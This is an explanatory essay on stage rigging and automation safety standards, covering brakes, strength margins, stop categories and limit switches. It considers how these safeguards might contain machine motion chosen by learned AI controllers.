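# Stage automation and rigging safety as a precedent for AI-controlled machines

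## How scenery and performers are moved, and who controls the movement

Stage automation is the use of motors and computers to move scenery, lighting equipment and people during a live show. Rigging is the older craft of holding those loads in the air with ropes, pulleys, steelwork and fittings. A theatre that uses both runs heavy machinery while people are underneath, often in the dark, and the trade has written detailed standards for doing so. Those standards cover motion that people have planned and rehearsed. They are relevant to AI safety because engineers now let trained models control machines, and stage engineers have long worked on the similar problem of protecting people from a computer that moves heavy objects and may make mistakes.

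### The machinery

A large theatre has a fly tower above the stage, a space often more than twice as high as the opening the audience looks through, so that a full-height backdrop can be raised out of sight. Scenery and lights hang from battens, which are horizontal pipes or trusses that span the stage. Several lines run from each batten to pulleys at the top of the tower, and then to whatever lifts it.

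In many theatres, a stagehand still moves scenery with a manual counterweight set. The stagehand pulls an operating rope, and weights in a guided frame balance all or most of the load. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notes that almost any operator can move a balanced set and keep control of it. A motorised hoist uses an electric motor instead, which typically turns a drum that winds the wire ropes in or lets them out. Some hoists have a single line and work alone or in groups. Touring concerts rely on electric chain hoists that crews can pack into a truck.

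Other machines move the floor. Stage lifts raise platforms, sometimes with an orchestra or a whole set on them. Turntables revolve, and wagons carry scenery on from the side. CEN's *prEN 17206-1* (2025), a draft revision of the European standard for stage machinery, lists twenty typical applications, including acoustic doors and trap elevators.

A performer flying system lifts a person in a harness on one or more lines. A crew may pull the lines by hand, or motors may drive them. The American standard, ESTA's *ANSI E1.43:2025*, covers both methods, as well as performers who hang in place. Actors' Equity, the union of American stage actors and stage managers, recommends that flying operators have no other duties during a flying cue.

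The operator of powered machinery works from a control desk. The draft American hoist standard, ESTA's *BSR E1.6-1*, defines a control station as having at least one device that starts motion (a "go" button, a joystick, or a pair of up and down buttons). The control systems vary widely in complexity. Small venues still move their curtains with simple motor starters, according to Machine Design's *That's entertainment*. Other systems run long sequences of programmed movements. The equipment company PRG says on its *Stage Command System* page that its cue-based control dates to 1988 and *The Phantom of the Opera*.

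### One cue, from the button to the load

A cue is a movement that someone programs in advance and starts at a set moment in the show. Suppose a backdrop has to come down from 9 metres to 1 metre above the stage in ten seconds, as the lights fade. In rehearsal the operator enters the destination, duration and acceleration into the show computer, the programmable system that stores and runs the cues. If the backdrop speeds up for two seconds and slows down for two seconds, it has to travel at 1 metre per second for the six seconds in between. Five seconds after the start, it should be exactly 5 metres above the stage.

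During the performance, the stage manager calls the cue over a headset and the operator presses "go". ESTA (2024), summarising a proposed standard for stage controls, describes the signal path from the operator's interface through wiring to a controller, and from there through more wiring to the machine. In the example, the show computer turns the cue into a stream of target positions and sends them to the drive, the electronics that power the motor. The drive energises the motor, the brake opens, the drum pays out rope and the backdrop descends. A sensor on the shaft sends the actual height to the controller, which corrects any difference from the target. At 1 metre the motor brings the load to rest, the brake closes and the drive cuts power to the motor.

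Separate, safety-rated parts of the control system work alongside this chain and take no part in the choreography. They let power reach the motor only under certain conditions, such as that the batten has not overrun its travel and nobody has pressed an emergency stop. The standards reflect this division. CEN has one set of provisions for programmable systems that carry out safety functions and another for those that do not. ESTA's list of published American documents includes a network protocol for sharing the position and speed of moving objects, so that lights and video can follow a piece of scenery, and ESTA advises against using that data for anything safety-critical.

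ANSI E1.44, the standard for what ESTA's Stage Machinery Working Group calls a common show file, lets a touring production take a basic version of its movement cues to a theatre with different hoists and a different control desk. The file records the movements, and the machines that carry them out have their own brakes and limit switches.

### Loads over people

The simplest way to protect factory workers from a falling load is to keep them away from it, so B30.16, the overhead hoist standard from the American mechanical engineers' society ASME, prohibits lifting or suspending loads over people. Karl Ruling, then technical standards manager at ESTA, told Hoist Magazine that this made good sense in a factory, but that "lifting and suspending loads over people is exactly what we do". ESTA therefore wrote a chain hoist standard without that rule, first published in 2013.

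European law has a similar effect, through an exception that applies to theatres almost all the time. The 2009 directive on work equipment, which CEN quotes at the start of its draft, requires employers to keep workers out from under suspended loads unless the work cannot be done effectively without them there. It also prohibits moving loads over unprotected workplaces that people usually occupy, unless the work cannot be done properly any other way, in which case the employer must set and apply appropriate procedures.

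CEN's draft covers loads that move over people and unprotected areas, and loads that move in low light or behind stage fog and other masking effects. It applies to rehearsals and technical set-up as well as performances. The people underneath often cannot step aside. A singer has to stand on a mark, a dancer may be halfway through a lift, and a stagehand in a blackout may be carrying one end of a table.

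General safety codes also leave gaps at these points. The European Machinery Directive excludes machinery that moves performers during artistic performances, so CEN covers it in the stage standard. In the United States, the ordinary elevator code leaves out stage and orchestra lifts, so ESTA has a separate standard for them. The trade has filled the gaps largely by writing its own rules, and Ruling gave two reasons for this in the same interview. Riggers needed an American National Standard that they could cite to government safety officials, and writing one let the industry make the requirements as loose or as tight as it thought appropriate. The obvious weakness is that the people who wrote the rules, though they know the machines best, also bear the cost of strict ones.

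### Faults, failures and stops

Performers cannot be kept at a distance from the machinery, so their protection has to come from the machine and the people who run it. Engineers use a small set of terms to specify that protection. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so a loaded batten over a dancer is a hazard even while it hangs still. CEN distinguishes hazards present throughout normal use, such as moving parts, from those that can appear unexpectedly, such as crushing when a machine starts by itself.

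A failure is the event in which a part stops being able to perform its function, and a fault is the state of being unable to perform it. If a brake spring snaps, that is a failure, and the brake has a fault from then on. A fault can also exist without an earlier failure. If an installer connects a limit switch to the wrong terminals, the system has a fault from its first day, though nothing has broken.

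CEN adds a note that the concept of failure, as defined, does not apply to items consisting only of software. A program does not wear out, so if it gives a bad command, either the mistake was in it from the start or someone entered bad data. An operator who types 0.1 metres instead of 1 metre produces a dangerous cue even if the machine is working perfectly. Replacing worn parts does not prevent such errors, and they deserve particular attention when the software is a trained model.

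The safe state is the condition a machine should reach when something goes wrong. For a batten full of lights, it is usually standstill, with the brake closed and no torque from the motor. A performer stopped ten metres up still has to be brought down, so Actors' Equity wants everyone who might have to carry out the rescue plan to rehearse it.

A safety function protects against one particular hazard by bringing a machine to its safe state or keeping it there. One of CEN's worked examples is protection against crushing and shearing at an orchestra pit lift. A simple version would be a pressure-sensitive strip under the edge of the stage that stops the rising platform when a foot touches the strip. The same lift would need a separate safety function for overload. Each function also needs a stated level of reliability, which engineers express on the SIL or PL scale.

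The general electrical standards for machinery, NFPA 79 in the United States and EN 60204-1 in Europe, define three numbered categories of stop.

- In a category 0 stop the control system cuts power to the motor at once. If a batten overruns its last limit switch, for example, power goes off and the brake alone arrests the load, possibly with a jolt.
- A category 1 stop first slows the machine under control and then cuts the power. It suits a turntable with actors standing on it, since a sudden halt could throw them over.
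- In a category 2 stop the machine slows under control and the power stays on. A wagon that pauses for a few seconds between two movements can stop this way, with its motor holding position.

Cutting power immediately is therefore not always the safest way to stop a machine. Engineers have to decide which type of stop does the least harm for each machine, and sometimes for each hazard. They make that choice at the design stage, using a risk assessment, rather than when something goes wrong.

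### Who writes the rules

In the United States the rules come mainly from ESTA, the Entertainment Services and Technology Association. ANSI accredits ESTA to develop American National Standards, and those for stage equipment have numbers beginning with E1. Approved documents have the prefix "ANSI", while drafts have "BSR", after the board that approves them. ESTA publishes the standards but does not inspect or certify anything, and under the disclaimer in its hoist draft, compliance is entirely the responsibility of the manufacturer or provider.

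In Europe, stage machinery standards come from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Its standard, EN 17206, covers in one document most of what ESTA divides among several. Because EN 17206 applies to one specific class of machine, it takes precedence where it differs from the general machine safety standards. Outside checking is better established in Europe, at least in Germany, where workplace insurance bodies certify stage equipment. Lichter (2021), in *The rise of EN 17206, a new EU stage machinery standard*, noted that buyers outside Germany already valued those certificates over a manufacturer's own declaration, and thought EN 17206 could make them more relevant across Europe.

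Both of the central documents are under revision. EN 17206:2020, corrected in 2021, remains the European edition in force. CEN's draft *Entertainment technology* (2025) will replace it. According to its listing, the national comment period closed on 16 October 2025 and the publication date is 10 May 2027. The draft's cover carries a warning that the text may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard.

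The American hoist standard in force is ANSI E1.6-1-2021. A draft revision was open for public comment until 29 December 2025, according to USITT's *ESTA's Technical Standards Program Announces Six ESTA Standards Now in Public Review* (2025), and again until 13 April 2026, according to Live Design's *Twenty-Two ESTA Draft Standards In Review, Four Newly Published* (2026). The Association of British Theatre Technicians' *Five ESTA Standards Recently Published* (17 July 2026) does not list the revision among the approved standards.

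ANSI has probably not yet approved E1.64, the new American standard for stage machinery control systems. ESTA's working group on stage machinery does not include it in its list of publications, and neither of the 2026 announcements of new standards mentions it. The standard would set minimum requirements for the design, installation, operation and maintenance of control equipment. It first appears as a draft for comment in ABTT's *ESTA announces a dozen draft standards in public review* (2023), and a further round of comment ended on 8 April 2024. The revised hoist standard depends on E1.64, and ESTA directs readers of the hoist draft to use the two together. ESTA cites the control standard there as "ANSI E1.64", as though it were already approved, but gives no year.

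| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 17206:2020 | Stage machinery and its controls (Europe) | In force; revision in draft |
| ANSI E1.4-1-2022 | Manual counterweight sets | In force |
| ANSI E1.6-1-2021 | Powered hoists | In force; revision in draft |
| ANSI E1.6-2 to E1.6-5 | Electric chain hoists and their portable controls | In force; revision of E1.6-3 in draft |
| ANSI E1.42-2023 | Stage and orchestra lifts | In force |
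| ANSI E1.43-2025 | Performer flying | In force; replaced the 2016 edition |
| ANSI E1.44-2014 (R2019) | Show files for stage machinery | In force |
| BSR E1.64 | Stage machinery control systems | Draft; no sign of approval |
| ANSI E1.71-2023 | Powered curtain machines | In force |
| ANSI E1.72-2023 | Turntables, wagons and other floor machinery | In force |

### Motion that a model chooses

The principles in CEN's draft also apply to installations based on new technologies that the draft does not explicitly mention, provided that they work in a similar way or serve similar purposes. It is less clear whether two kinds of AI system count as "similar".

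A learned controller is a trained model whose outputs set a machine's motion. An example is a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs joint speeds for a robot arm many times a second. A tool-using agent is an AI system that works on a task by calling software functions, some of which may move machines. An agent preparing a stage for the second act might look up the height of each batten and then call the function that starts a hoist.

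Everyone concerned could know before the show that the backdrop in the example would be 5 metres up after five seconds. The operator could therefore see that it was late, and the dancer underneath had rehearsed with it. When a model works out the movement as it goes, nobody knows in advance where the scenery will be. A brake still grips and a limit switch still cuts the power, whatever the cue was, but other safeguards, above all rehearsal, depend completely on the script. Can safeguards built for scripted motion protect people from motion that a model chooses?

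## Holding the load: counterweights, brakes and strength margins

Some stage safeguards work without software, so a wrong cue does not weaken them. Counterweights balance a load, and brakes hold it when the power goes off. Engineers make ropes and steelwork far stronger than an ordinary performance requires, so they can carry the load through a jolt.

### Balancing a load by hand

In a one-to-one counterweight set, wire ropes run from the batten up to pulleys at the top of the tower and down to the arbor, the guided frame that holds the weights. When the arbor comes down a metre, the batten goes up a metre, so equal weights on the two sides balance and the stagehand has to overcome little more than friction. The operating rope connects to the top and bottom of the arbor and passes through a clamp called a rope lock.

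The rope lock holds a balanced set in place, so it does not have to be strong. PLASA's *Manual Counterweight Rigging Systems* (2014), a predecessor of the current American standard, requires the lock to hold a difference of 23 kg between the two sides. Any larger difference counts as an "out-of-balance condition". Each counterweight may have a mass of up to 13.6 kg, so two surplus weights of that mass would exceed the limit.

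A set is most likely to go out of balance when a crew loads or unloads it. The crew lowers the batten to working height, which brings the arbor to the top of its travel, beside a high platform where other stagehands handle the weights. Scenery has to go on before the weights. This makes the batten too heavy until the weights are added, but it is already at the bottom, and a fixed stop keeps the arbor from rising further. During unloading, the weights have to come off before the scenery. If the stagehands below remove the scenery too early, the arbor is the heavier side and can fall the full height of the tower.

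Suppose a bare batten weighs 50 kg and carries 100 kg of scenery, balanced by 150 kg on the arbor. The crew removes the scenery but forgets to unload the arbor. Ignoring friction, the extra 100 kg pulls the arbor down with a force of about 980 N. That force accelerates the 200 kg still on the ropes, so the arbor speeds up at about half the rate of free fall. After 12 metres, a little over two seconds later, it is moving at nearly 11 metres per second, and the empty batten is rising just as fast.

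Nobody can stop the runaway set in the example by pulling on a rope. *Machinery for stages and other production areas* (2025), a draft from the European committee CEN, takes 200 N as the force one person applies by hand, and would require the holding device on a manual counterweight set to withstand twice that, or 400 N. The runaway set pulls about two and a half times as hard. The American lock, at 23 kg, has to resist only about 225 N. The remaining protection is against the consequences. PLASA requires a stop at the bottom that can support a fully loaded arbor, along with plates and collars that keep the weights from spilling out on impact.

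A counterweight set is very safe while it is balanced, but only the crew keeps it balanced, because the hardware does not prevent them from loading it in the wrong order.

### Two brakes that close by themselves

A motorised hoist usually has no counterweight, so the motor and brakes have to carry the whole load. CEN distinguishes between two kinds of device. A load holding device, such as a rope lock or locking pin, keeps a stationary load in place. A load securing device can also stop a moving load, which a hoist needs because power may fail during a movement.

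The American draft, ESTA's *Powered Rigging Systems*, requires at least two load securing devices that function independently. At least one has to engage automatically when the operator releases the controls or the drive loses power, and none may need external power to engage. Each must be able to stop and hold 1.1 times the static load, which is the load at rest. It must also be possible to test each device separately.

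Most of these conditions deal with single faults that could disable both brakes, or with faults that could stay hidden. If the same switch controlled both brakes, welded contacts in that switch would keep both open, so CEN requires at least two independent devices to engage them. Separate testing matters because a hoist with a worn-out lining on one brake still stops normally on the other, and the crew may learn of the fault only when the second brake fails too.

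The brake needs no external power to close because a spring closes it. While the hoist is moving, an electromagnet holds the brake open against the spring, and when the current stops, the spring pushes the brake shut. The CEN draft allows only weights or guided compression springs to supply the braking force. A compression spring can still push after it snaps, provided that the broken coils do not wind into each other, and the draft requires a design that keeps them from doing so.

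Both drafts permit fewer than two full brakes in some cases, but the designer must justify this with a risk assessment. The ESTA draft allows a gearbox that is hard to drive backwards, or a device that slows the load without stopping it, to replace one of the two brakes if the designer has dealt with the hazard of the load coming down when the remaining brake releases or fails. The CEN draft allows a single device if its own mechanics keep the load from running away even during motion, as some worm gears do. It also allows one ordinary device where the risk assessment shows that one is enough.

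The case for fewer brakes is strongest for wagons and turntables, because they cannot fall. A second brake may create a hazard by stopping them too sharply. CEN allows designers to leave out load securing devices altogether only if several drives move one load and the remaining drives can hold it safely when one fails.

A brake also has to stay connected to the load. In many hoists, a gearbox and a shaft sit between the brake and the drum. If the shaft breaks, even a working brake can no longer hold the load. CEN therefore prohibits slipping clutches between the load and the load securing devices of a lifting machine, and requires every drive component between them to withstand twice the characteristic load without permanent deformation.

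### Why cutting the power makes a hoist safe

A spring-closed brake holds the load without electricity and needs current only to open. It therefore closes if the power fails, a fuse blows or the brake cable is severed. A show computer may have the wrong height for a batten or freeze mid-cue, but it cannot hold the brake open once the current is cut. The hoist's other safety devices can therefore be simple, because a limit switch or an emergency stop only has to interrupt a circuit rather than calculate a safe movement.

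The brake closes only if its own circuit loses power. On a fixed-speed hoist, the brake commonly takes its power from the same wires as the motor, so a switch that disconnects the motor also closes the brake. On a variable-speed hoist, the brake has its own supply. According to ESTA, if a technician isolates only the motor and an operator then commands a movement, the load can drop because the brake opens as usual but the motor produces no torque. The draft therefore requires the disconnecting switch to cut power to the brake at the same time, so a variable-speed hoist needs a switch with at least five poles instead of three.

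A hoist can be more dangerous with partial power than with none. Larger hoist motors run on a three-phase supply, which can lose one of its phases, commonly after an electrical storm. The motor then cannot produce torque from a standstill, yet in many cases the brake still opens. ESTA warns that the load may run down even if the operator has pressed "up", and requires protection wherever the loss of a phase would create a hazard. The spring brake, though independent of software, still relies on wiring that somebody has to design and check. Cutting the power also does not make every machine safe, since a drone or a walking robot falls when its power goes off.

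### How much stronger than the load

Brakes and counterweights cannot hold a load if the rope breaks. To decide how strong a part must be, engineers consider three loads. The static load is the load at rest. The characteristic load is the greatest load in normal use, including the forces of acceleration. The peak load, which CEN calls the exceptional load, is the greatest load in abnormal events, such as a sudden stop or a batten catching on something. A part's design factor is the ratio of its strength to one of these loads.

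The basic principle of the CEN draft is that a single fault must not bring the load down. Designers can meet it with redundancy, so that a second part takes over if the first fails, or by designing a single part for twice the characteristic load. The draft therefore permits a hoist with only one rope. The calculation method's normal safety factors apply in addition to the doubling, and the part must also withstand the exceptional load once. For slow lifting, at up to 0.2 metres per second with nobody in the danger area, designers may leave acceleration forces out of the characteristic load.

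Designing a part to hold twice its expected load helps when scenery weighs more than expected or the part has lost some strength. If a rigger leaves a shackle open, that extra strength doesn't help, but a second, separate suspension might.

CEN requires a wire rope to be ten times as strong as the characteristic load and twice as strong as the exceptional load. The factor of ten falls to five for ropes that pull tracked scenery or guided wagons, where a break would not drop anything. ESTA sets three factors for the ropes of a powered hoist: 8 on the static load, 5 on the characteristic load and 1.33 on the peak load. A rope has to satisfy all three, so its minimum strength is the highest that any of them requires.

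The factor for peak loads is much smaller because the machine only has to withstand them without letting the load fall, not move them routinely. ESTA explains that the larger factors should give equipment that performs well throughout its life, as long as people use it within its limits. The draft says that designers cannot foresee every peak load but should anticipate those that are likely or would have very serious consequences.

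The American figures come from a draft, but they date back to at least 2012. PLASA's *Powered Hoist Systems* (2012) has the same two load securing devices, the same three rope factors and the same rule that a category 0 stop must not damage the machine. The edition in force, ESTA's *Powered Hoist Systems* (2021), is only a limited revision of the previous one. According to ESTA's *E1.6-1, Powered Hoist Systems Public Review 1 Comment Resolutions*, the first public review drew seven comments from one respondent, none about these rules. One comment pointed out that "6X" was missing from the strength requirement for pulley blocks, because somebody had accidentally deleted it while preparing the clean copy.

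### One hoist under five conditions

An annex to the American draft gives a worked example of a hoist with two lines and an evenly loaded batten. The batten and its load weigh 4,700 N, roughly the weight of 480 kg, so each line carries 2,350 N at rest. The hoist moves at up to 0.25 metres per second and takes half a second to reach that speed. This acceleration, about 5% of gravity, raises the total load to 4,935 N.

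If the power fails while the batten is descending, the brake stops it much more abruptly. ESTA puts the deceleration at 75% of gravity, which brings the total force to 8,225 N. At that rate the batten would stop in about a thirtieth of a second, after travelling 4 millimetres.

A snag is worse. If the batten catches under a fixed piece of scenery on its way up, the motor keeps pulling until it stalls, at roughly three times its full-load torque, and the total tension in the lines reaches 14,100 N. The two lines share this equally if the obstruction is at the middle of the batten, but if it is at one end, the nearer line takes about 14,000 N and the other takes 100 N. That is six times the nearer line's normal 2,350 N, although the load on the batten has not changed.

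The table also lists the strength that one line would need under each draft's factors. The American draft has a factor for all five conditions, but the European draft has none for a load at rest.

| Condition | Load on the hoist | Load on the busier line | Strength needed, American draft | Strength needed, European draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 4,700 N | 2,350 N | 18,800 N | – |
| Normal motion | 4,935 N | 2,468 N | 12,338 N | 24,675 N |
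| Uncontrolled stop | 8,225 N | 4,113 N | 5,470 N | 8,225 N |
| Stall, snag at the centre | 14,100 N | 7,050 N | 9,377 N | 14,100 N |
| Stall, snag at one end | 14,100 N | 14,000 N | 18,620 N | 28,000 N |

Under the American factors the line needs a strength of 18,800 N. The load at rest sets this figure, but the snag at one end requires almost as much, 18,620 N. ESTA would let designers reduce the first two factors to 6.5 and 4, an option the 2012 edition did not have, if a qualified person has confirmed the loads and someone inspects the ropes either daily or before they have bent over a pulley or drum a thousand times. In this example the reduction would lower the required strength by only 180 N, because the snag would still require 18,620 N.

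The European figure is higher, at 28,000 N, but the two are not fully comparable because ESTA counts the strength that remains after losses at the end fittings, while CEN applies its factors to the rope alone. Those losses may be up to a fifth of the rope's strength, so with the worst permitted fitting, the American rope would need a strength of 23,500 N before them. A European designer could also add an overload sensor that stops the motor before it stalls, which would lower the exceptional load.

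The margin shrinks on a wide batten. With eight lines and a motor that stalls at three times its load, a snag at one end could put 24 times the normal load on a single line, far beyond a safety factor of 8. In 2012, PLASA allowed designers to assume that the peak load on one line would not exceed six times the characteristic load. ESTA now makes this a limit that the load must not exceed, but its explanatory note still records the assumption that such a snag may break a single rope or fitting. The margins therefore make it unlikely that the whole batten will fall, but they do not guarantee that every line will survive.

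The motor determines the stall load. A mistaken cue can drive the batten into an obstruction, but neither it nor a bad output from a learned controller could make this motor pull much harder than 14,100 N. An engineer can therefore choose the rope without knowing anything about the program. The exception is motion that lets a rope go slack. If the load then drops, or the hoist snatches it up from rest, the jolt can be well above the force the motor alone could exert.

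### A machine that survives its own safeguards

When a brake stops a falling load, the force goes into the ropes, the pulleys and the building. In the example, the stop alone adds 75% to the load on the hoist. An emergency stop could therefore cause an accident if the system were too weak. ESTA requires the system to withstand a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, without any part breaking or permanently deforming.

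The building also needs a strength margin. If the whole theatre loses power, every moving hoist stops at the same moment. Twenty hoists like the one in the example, all descending, would add about 70,000 N to the load on the roof, equal to the weight of about seven tonnes of scenery. ESTA gives this as one reason to limit how many hoists may run at once. A control system that exceeds this limit creates a danger even if every movement is correct and every brake works.

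The force of a stop is hard to calculate. According to CEN, the motor torque disappears first and the braking torque builds up only after a delay. During that delay, a descending load speeds up. In free fall, the load would gain almost 1 metre per second in a tenth of a second, though the inertia of the motor and gears keeps the actual gain lower. The brake then has to stop a load moving faster than the hoist was meant to move it.

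The ropes also stretch. When the force on a load hanging from an elastic rope changes suddenly, the load overshoots, like a weight hung on a spring and released. CEN recommends allowing for this by doubling the change in force calculated for rigid ropes. If the 8,225 N in the American example came from such a calculation, the correction would raise it to 11,750 N.

A stop on the way up can be even worse. If the drum stops very quickly, the load keeps rising for a moment, the rope goes slack, and the load then falls and jerks the rope tight. The simple doubling no longer applies, and CEN advises that designers may need a simulation.

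A stronger brake stops the load sooner but puts more force on everything between the load and the roof, so it is not always safer. Two brakes that close at the same time can grip twice as hard as one. CEN's draft lets the second brake close slightly later if a risk assessment supports it. The designer then has to include in the exceptional load the case where a control circuit fault removes the delay. The draft also requires a test before first use, in which the hoist lowers 1.1 times its rated load at full speed and the testers cut all power at once.

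All these calculations assume that hard stops are rare. CEN defines exceptional loads as infrequent and notes that engineers usually leave them out when they assess fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. That is reasonable for a show that runs the same rehearsed cues every night, but it may not be for a learned controller whose movements vary, if a separate safety system cuts the power whenever the controller makes a mistake. If these stops happened many times a day, the designer would have to treat the uncontrolled stop as part of normal use and apply the factor of ten to it. Each line in the example would then need a strength of about 41,000 N under the European draft, instead of 28,000 N.

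## Limits on travel, speed and load

A hoist's brake needs a trigger, which is often a limit on height, speed or load beyond which the machine has to stop. If a batten rises too far, it jams against the pulleys at the top of the tower while the motor keeps pulling on the ropes. If it descends too far, it lands on the stage or on someone standing there.

### Three limits at each end of the travel

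If a batten rising at full speed misses its stop, it first reaches the soft limit, a height stored in the show computer. The program compares this height with the reading from a position sensor, usually an encoder, which measures how far a shaft has turned. When the two match, the program stops the batten without cutting the power and accepts only commands to move back. ESTA lets soft limits use any type of position sensor, even one without a safety rating, because they are meant to complete programmed movements and keep loads from touching other objects. Soft limits fail if the program freezes or has the wrong height, for example because a technician replaced the encoder and forgot to reset its zero.

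CEN sets no specific requirements for programs that perform no safety tasks, but the computer must not affect whether a safety device works. This rule is the most relevant to learned controllers because it allows a program of unknown quality to choose the movements, provided the program cannot weaken the devices that stop them.

The initial limit comes next and is normally a switch that the moving machinery strikes. Installers can gear it to the hoist, mount it beside a counterweight arbor or place it in the path of the load. The switch acts on the device that controls the motor, so the hoist stops even if the show computer is still commanding it to rise. Current flows through the switch during normal running and stops when the contacts open, so a break in the switch's cable also stops the hoist. The operator sees which limit the hoist has struck and can drive the hoist only away from that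 limit.

The ultimate limit lies beyond the initial limit and cuts the power by a path that the normal stopping circuit does not use. ESTA requires both limits at each end of travel on every hoist. After an ultimate limit trips, the control system has to report a fault, and the operator can restart the hoist only with a special override, which permits movement back the way it came. This extra step makes sense because, outside a test, a batten can reach the ultimate limit only if something else has failed.

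### Why the last limit has its own way of cutting power

On a fixed-speed hoist, two contactors control the motor, one for raising the batten and one for lowering it. A contactor is a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed. When the batten strikes the initial limit, the electromagnet loses its current and the contactor should spring open.

Switching a motor creates an arc that can melt the contacts and weld them together, and current then reaches the motor whatever the control circuit does. Neither releasing the button nor reaching the initial limit stops the motor, because both work by switching off the electromagnet that holds the contacts closed. On a hoist whose brake shares the motor's supply, the welded contacts also keep the brake released.

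Variable-speed hoists use an electronic drive instead, and ESTA warns that a misconfigured drive can leave a motor running in the same way. For example, a technician might fit a replacement drive and leave it on factory settings that ignore the terminal wired to the limit switch.

The ultimate limit therefore opens a separate contactor in the supply to the reversing contactors or the drive. This cuts the power to everything downstream, so a welded contact or a wrong setting there cannot keep the motor running.

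On a variable-speed hoist, ESTA lets the ultimate limit use the drive's safe torque off input instead. A drive turns the motor by switching transistors in a precise pattern, and safe torque off blocks the pulses that switch them, so the motor produces no torque. CEN points out that this does not isolate the electrical supply, so a technician must not rely on it to make the terminals safe to touch. Safe torque off also does not hold a load, so the brake has to close at the same time.

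The separate contactor could also weld shut, and because it rarely has to act, people might not notice for years. CEN requires duplicate switching devices in safety circuits, each with its own monitoring, unless the designer can prove that a single channel is reliable enough.

CEN's draft contradicts itself on how the ultimate limit should stop the machine. The main text allows a category 1 stop, while the table of information for users requires category 0. A category 1 stop is gentler, but it first relies on the drive, which may be the part that has failed. If a faulty drive kept a hoist running at 0.914 metres per second for half a second before a timer cut the power, the batten would travel another 46 centimetres.

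### When "up" becomes "down"

The direction of a three-phase motor depends on the order of its three supply phases, so reversing contactors change the direction by swapping two of them. An electrician who accidentally swaps two phases in the building's supply therefore makes every fixed-speed hoist run backwards. ESTA describes such reversals as common after someone replaces a transformer or works on the distribution panel.

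Suppose an operator presses "up" on the morning after such work, and the batten goes down. At the bottom it strikes the lower initial limit, which blocks the "down" command. Only the limit at the top of the tower blocks "up", so the batten continues past the switch. The ultimate limit then stops it by cutting the power in both directions.

The hoist is still dangerous after it stops. If the control system uses the switch's position to determine which direction leads back, it will accept only an "up" command, which would drive the batten further down. Someone has to find the cause before anyone uses the override.

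With some single-phase motors, the initial limits can fail to stop a hoist even when the wiring is correct. Most of these motors must stop before they can reverse. If a hoist is rising and the operator presses "down" before releasing "up", the motor keeps turning in its original direction. The upper initial limit blocks only the "up" command, so it doesn't stop the hoist while the control system is commanding "down". ESTA suggests switches that mechanically prevent both commands at once, or a timer that enforces a pause between them.

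In both cases the initial limit fails because it works only when the actual motion matches the command. ESTA requires protection against a wrong phase sequence wherever one would create a hazard, and a relay that checks the sequence before the hoist starts can provide this. Variable-speed drives are largely unaffected by a reversed supply because they first convert it to direct current, but swapping two wires between the drive and the motor still reverses the motor.

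### Whether an encoder can be the last limit

The two drafts differ on which devices may sense the ultimate limit. ESTA allows encoders within the normal range of travel, and as the initial limit if a risk assessment supports it, but says they "shall never be employed" as the ultimate limit. CEN's default is a mechanical switch, but it accepts position sensors for the initial limit, the ultimate limit or both, if the sensors and their electronics reach an equivalent safety rating.

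ESTA gives no reason for its ban, but some possible reasons are obvious. An encoder produces a reading, which electronics have to compare with a stored height before anything stops. The stored height may be wrong, or the encoder's coupling may slip so that the shaft turns without changing the reading. If the same encoder also serves the soft limit, one fault can disable both limits. A switch in the batten's path doesn't need a stored height. In a positive-break switch, rigid parts rather than a spring force the contacts open, so lightly welded contacts still separate.

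An ultimate limit switch opens the safety circuit directly, with no calculation in between. This is a stronger argument for the switch than the slipping coupling, because ESTA lets the hoist's own machinery drive the switch, and a switch geared to the drum can lose its connection too.

CEN specifies how reliable the function must be and leaves the choice of technology open. It adds two conditions that address part of the American concern. No single failure in the mechanical connection between machine and sensor may lead to danger, and the position sensor must stay active in every normal operating mode, including maintenance. A designer might meet the first condition by putting one encoder on the motor and another on the drum, and making the hoist stop if their readings are inconsistent.

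Industrial drives already offer this kind of function. The trade magazine Control Design describes "safely limited position", in which a drive monitors a load through encoder feedback and stops it if it leaves its permitted range. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, the simplest way to prevent movement is to disconnect the motor from its power supply, but this is often impossible when somebody has to work on a running machine. Engineers defined safe torque off, safely limited speed and similar drive functions for those situations.

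A rated encoder system can check itself continuously, whereas a limit switch may seize up unnoticed until the next test. But the encoder system is safe only if it is properly designed, configured and validated, and a theatre technician can check a switch by pushing its lever. In 2012 PLASA still required a mechanical switch for the ultimate limit. ESTA's draft no longer states this requirement explicitly, and its general rules for sensors cover optical and electronic types, so the American position has also changed a little.

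### Where to put the switch

A limit switch has to sit well short of the obstruction, because the batten keeps moving after striking it. The stopping distance is

s = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the hoist starts to slow down, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered during the delay and the second is the distance covered while slowing down.

One of ESTA's worked examples is a hoist that lifts 340 kg at up to 0.914 metres per second. If the batten is moving at that top speed and starts to slow after a delay of 0.2 seconds, decelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 0.18 metres during the delay and 0.21 metres while slowing down, or about 0.39 metres in all. A 25% increase in speed raises the total by about 40%, to about 0.55 metres, because the distance travelled while slowing down grows with the square of the speed.

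CEN requires the ultimate switch to be far enough from the hazard that, if the initial limit fails, a machine reaching the switch at maximum speed still stops in time. Since CEN's overspeed protection trips only above 1.25 times the rated speed, a cautious designer would allow for the longer stopping distance at that speed. If the batten would hit the pulleys at 18 metres, the ultimate switch should be no higher than 17.45 metres. The initial switch has to be another 0.39 metres lower, at about 17.05 metres, so that an ordinary limit stop ends before the batten reaches the ultimate switch. The soft limit can be just below the initial switch, because the show computer has the height in advance and can slow the batten before it gets there.

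In this example, the limits take up nearly a metre at the top of the tower. The table uses the same assumptions for other hoists in the two drafts.

| Hoist | Rated speed | Stopping distance at rated speed | Stopping distance at 1.25 times rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESTA's two-line hoist | 0.25 m/s | 0.07 m | 0.09 m |
| ESTA's 340 kg hoist | 0.914 m/s | 0.39 m | 0.55 m |
| CEN's three winches with a shared load | 1.2 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.86 m |
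| CEN's pair of winches for flying a performer | 2 m/s | 1.40 m | 2.06 m |

Slow hoists lose very little travel, but the performer's winches would lose about three and a half metres at each end. One solution is to allow full speed only in the middle of the range and enforce a lower speed near the ends. A safety-rated position sensor can do this because, unlike a single switch, it monitors the whole range.

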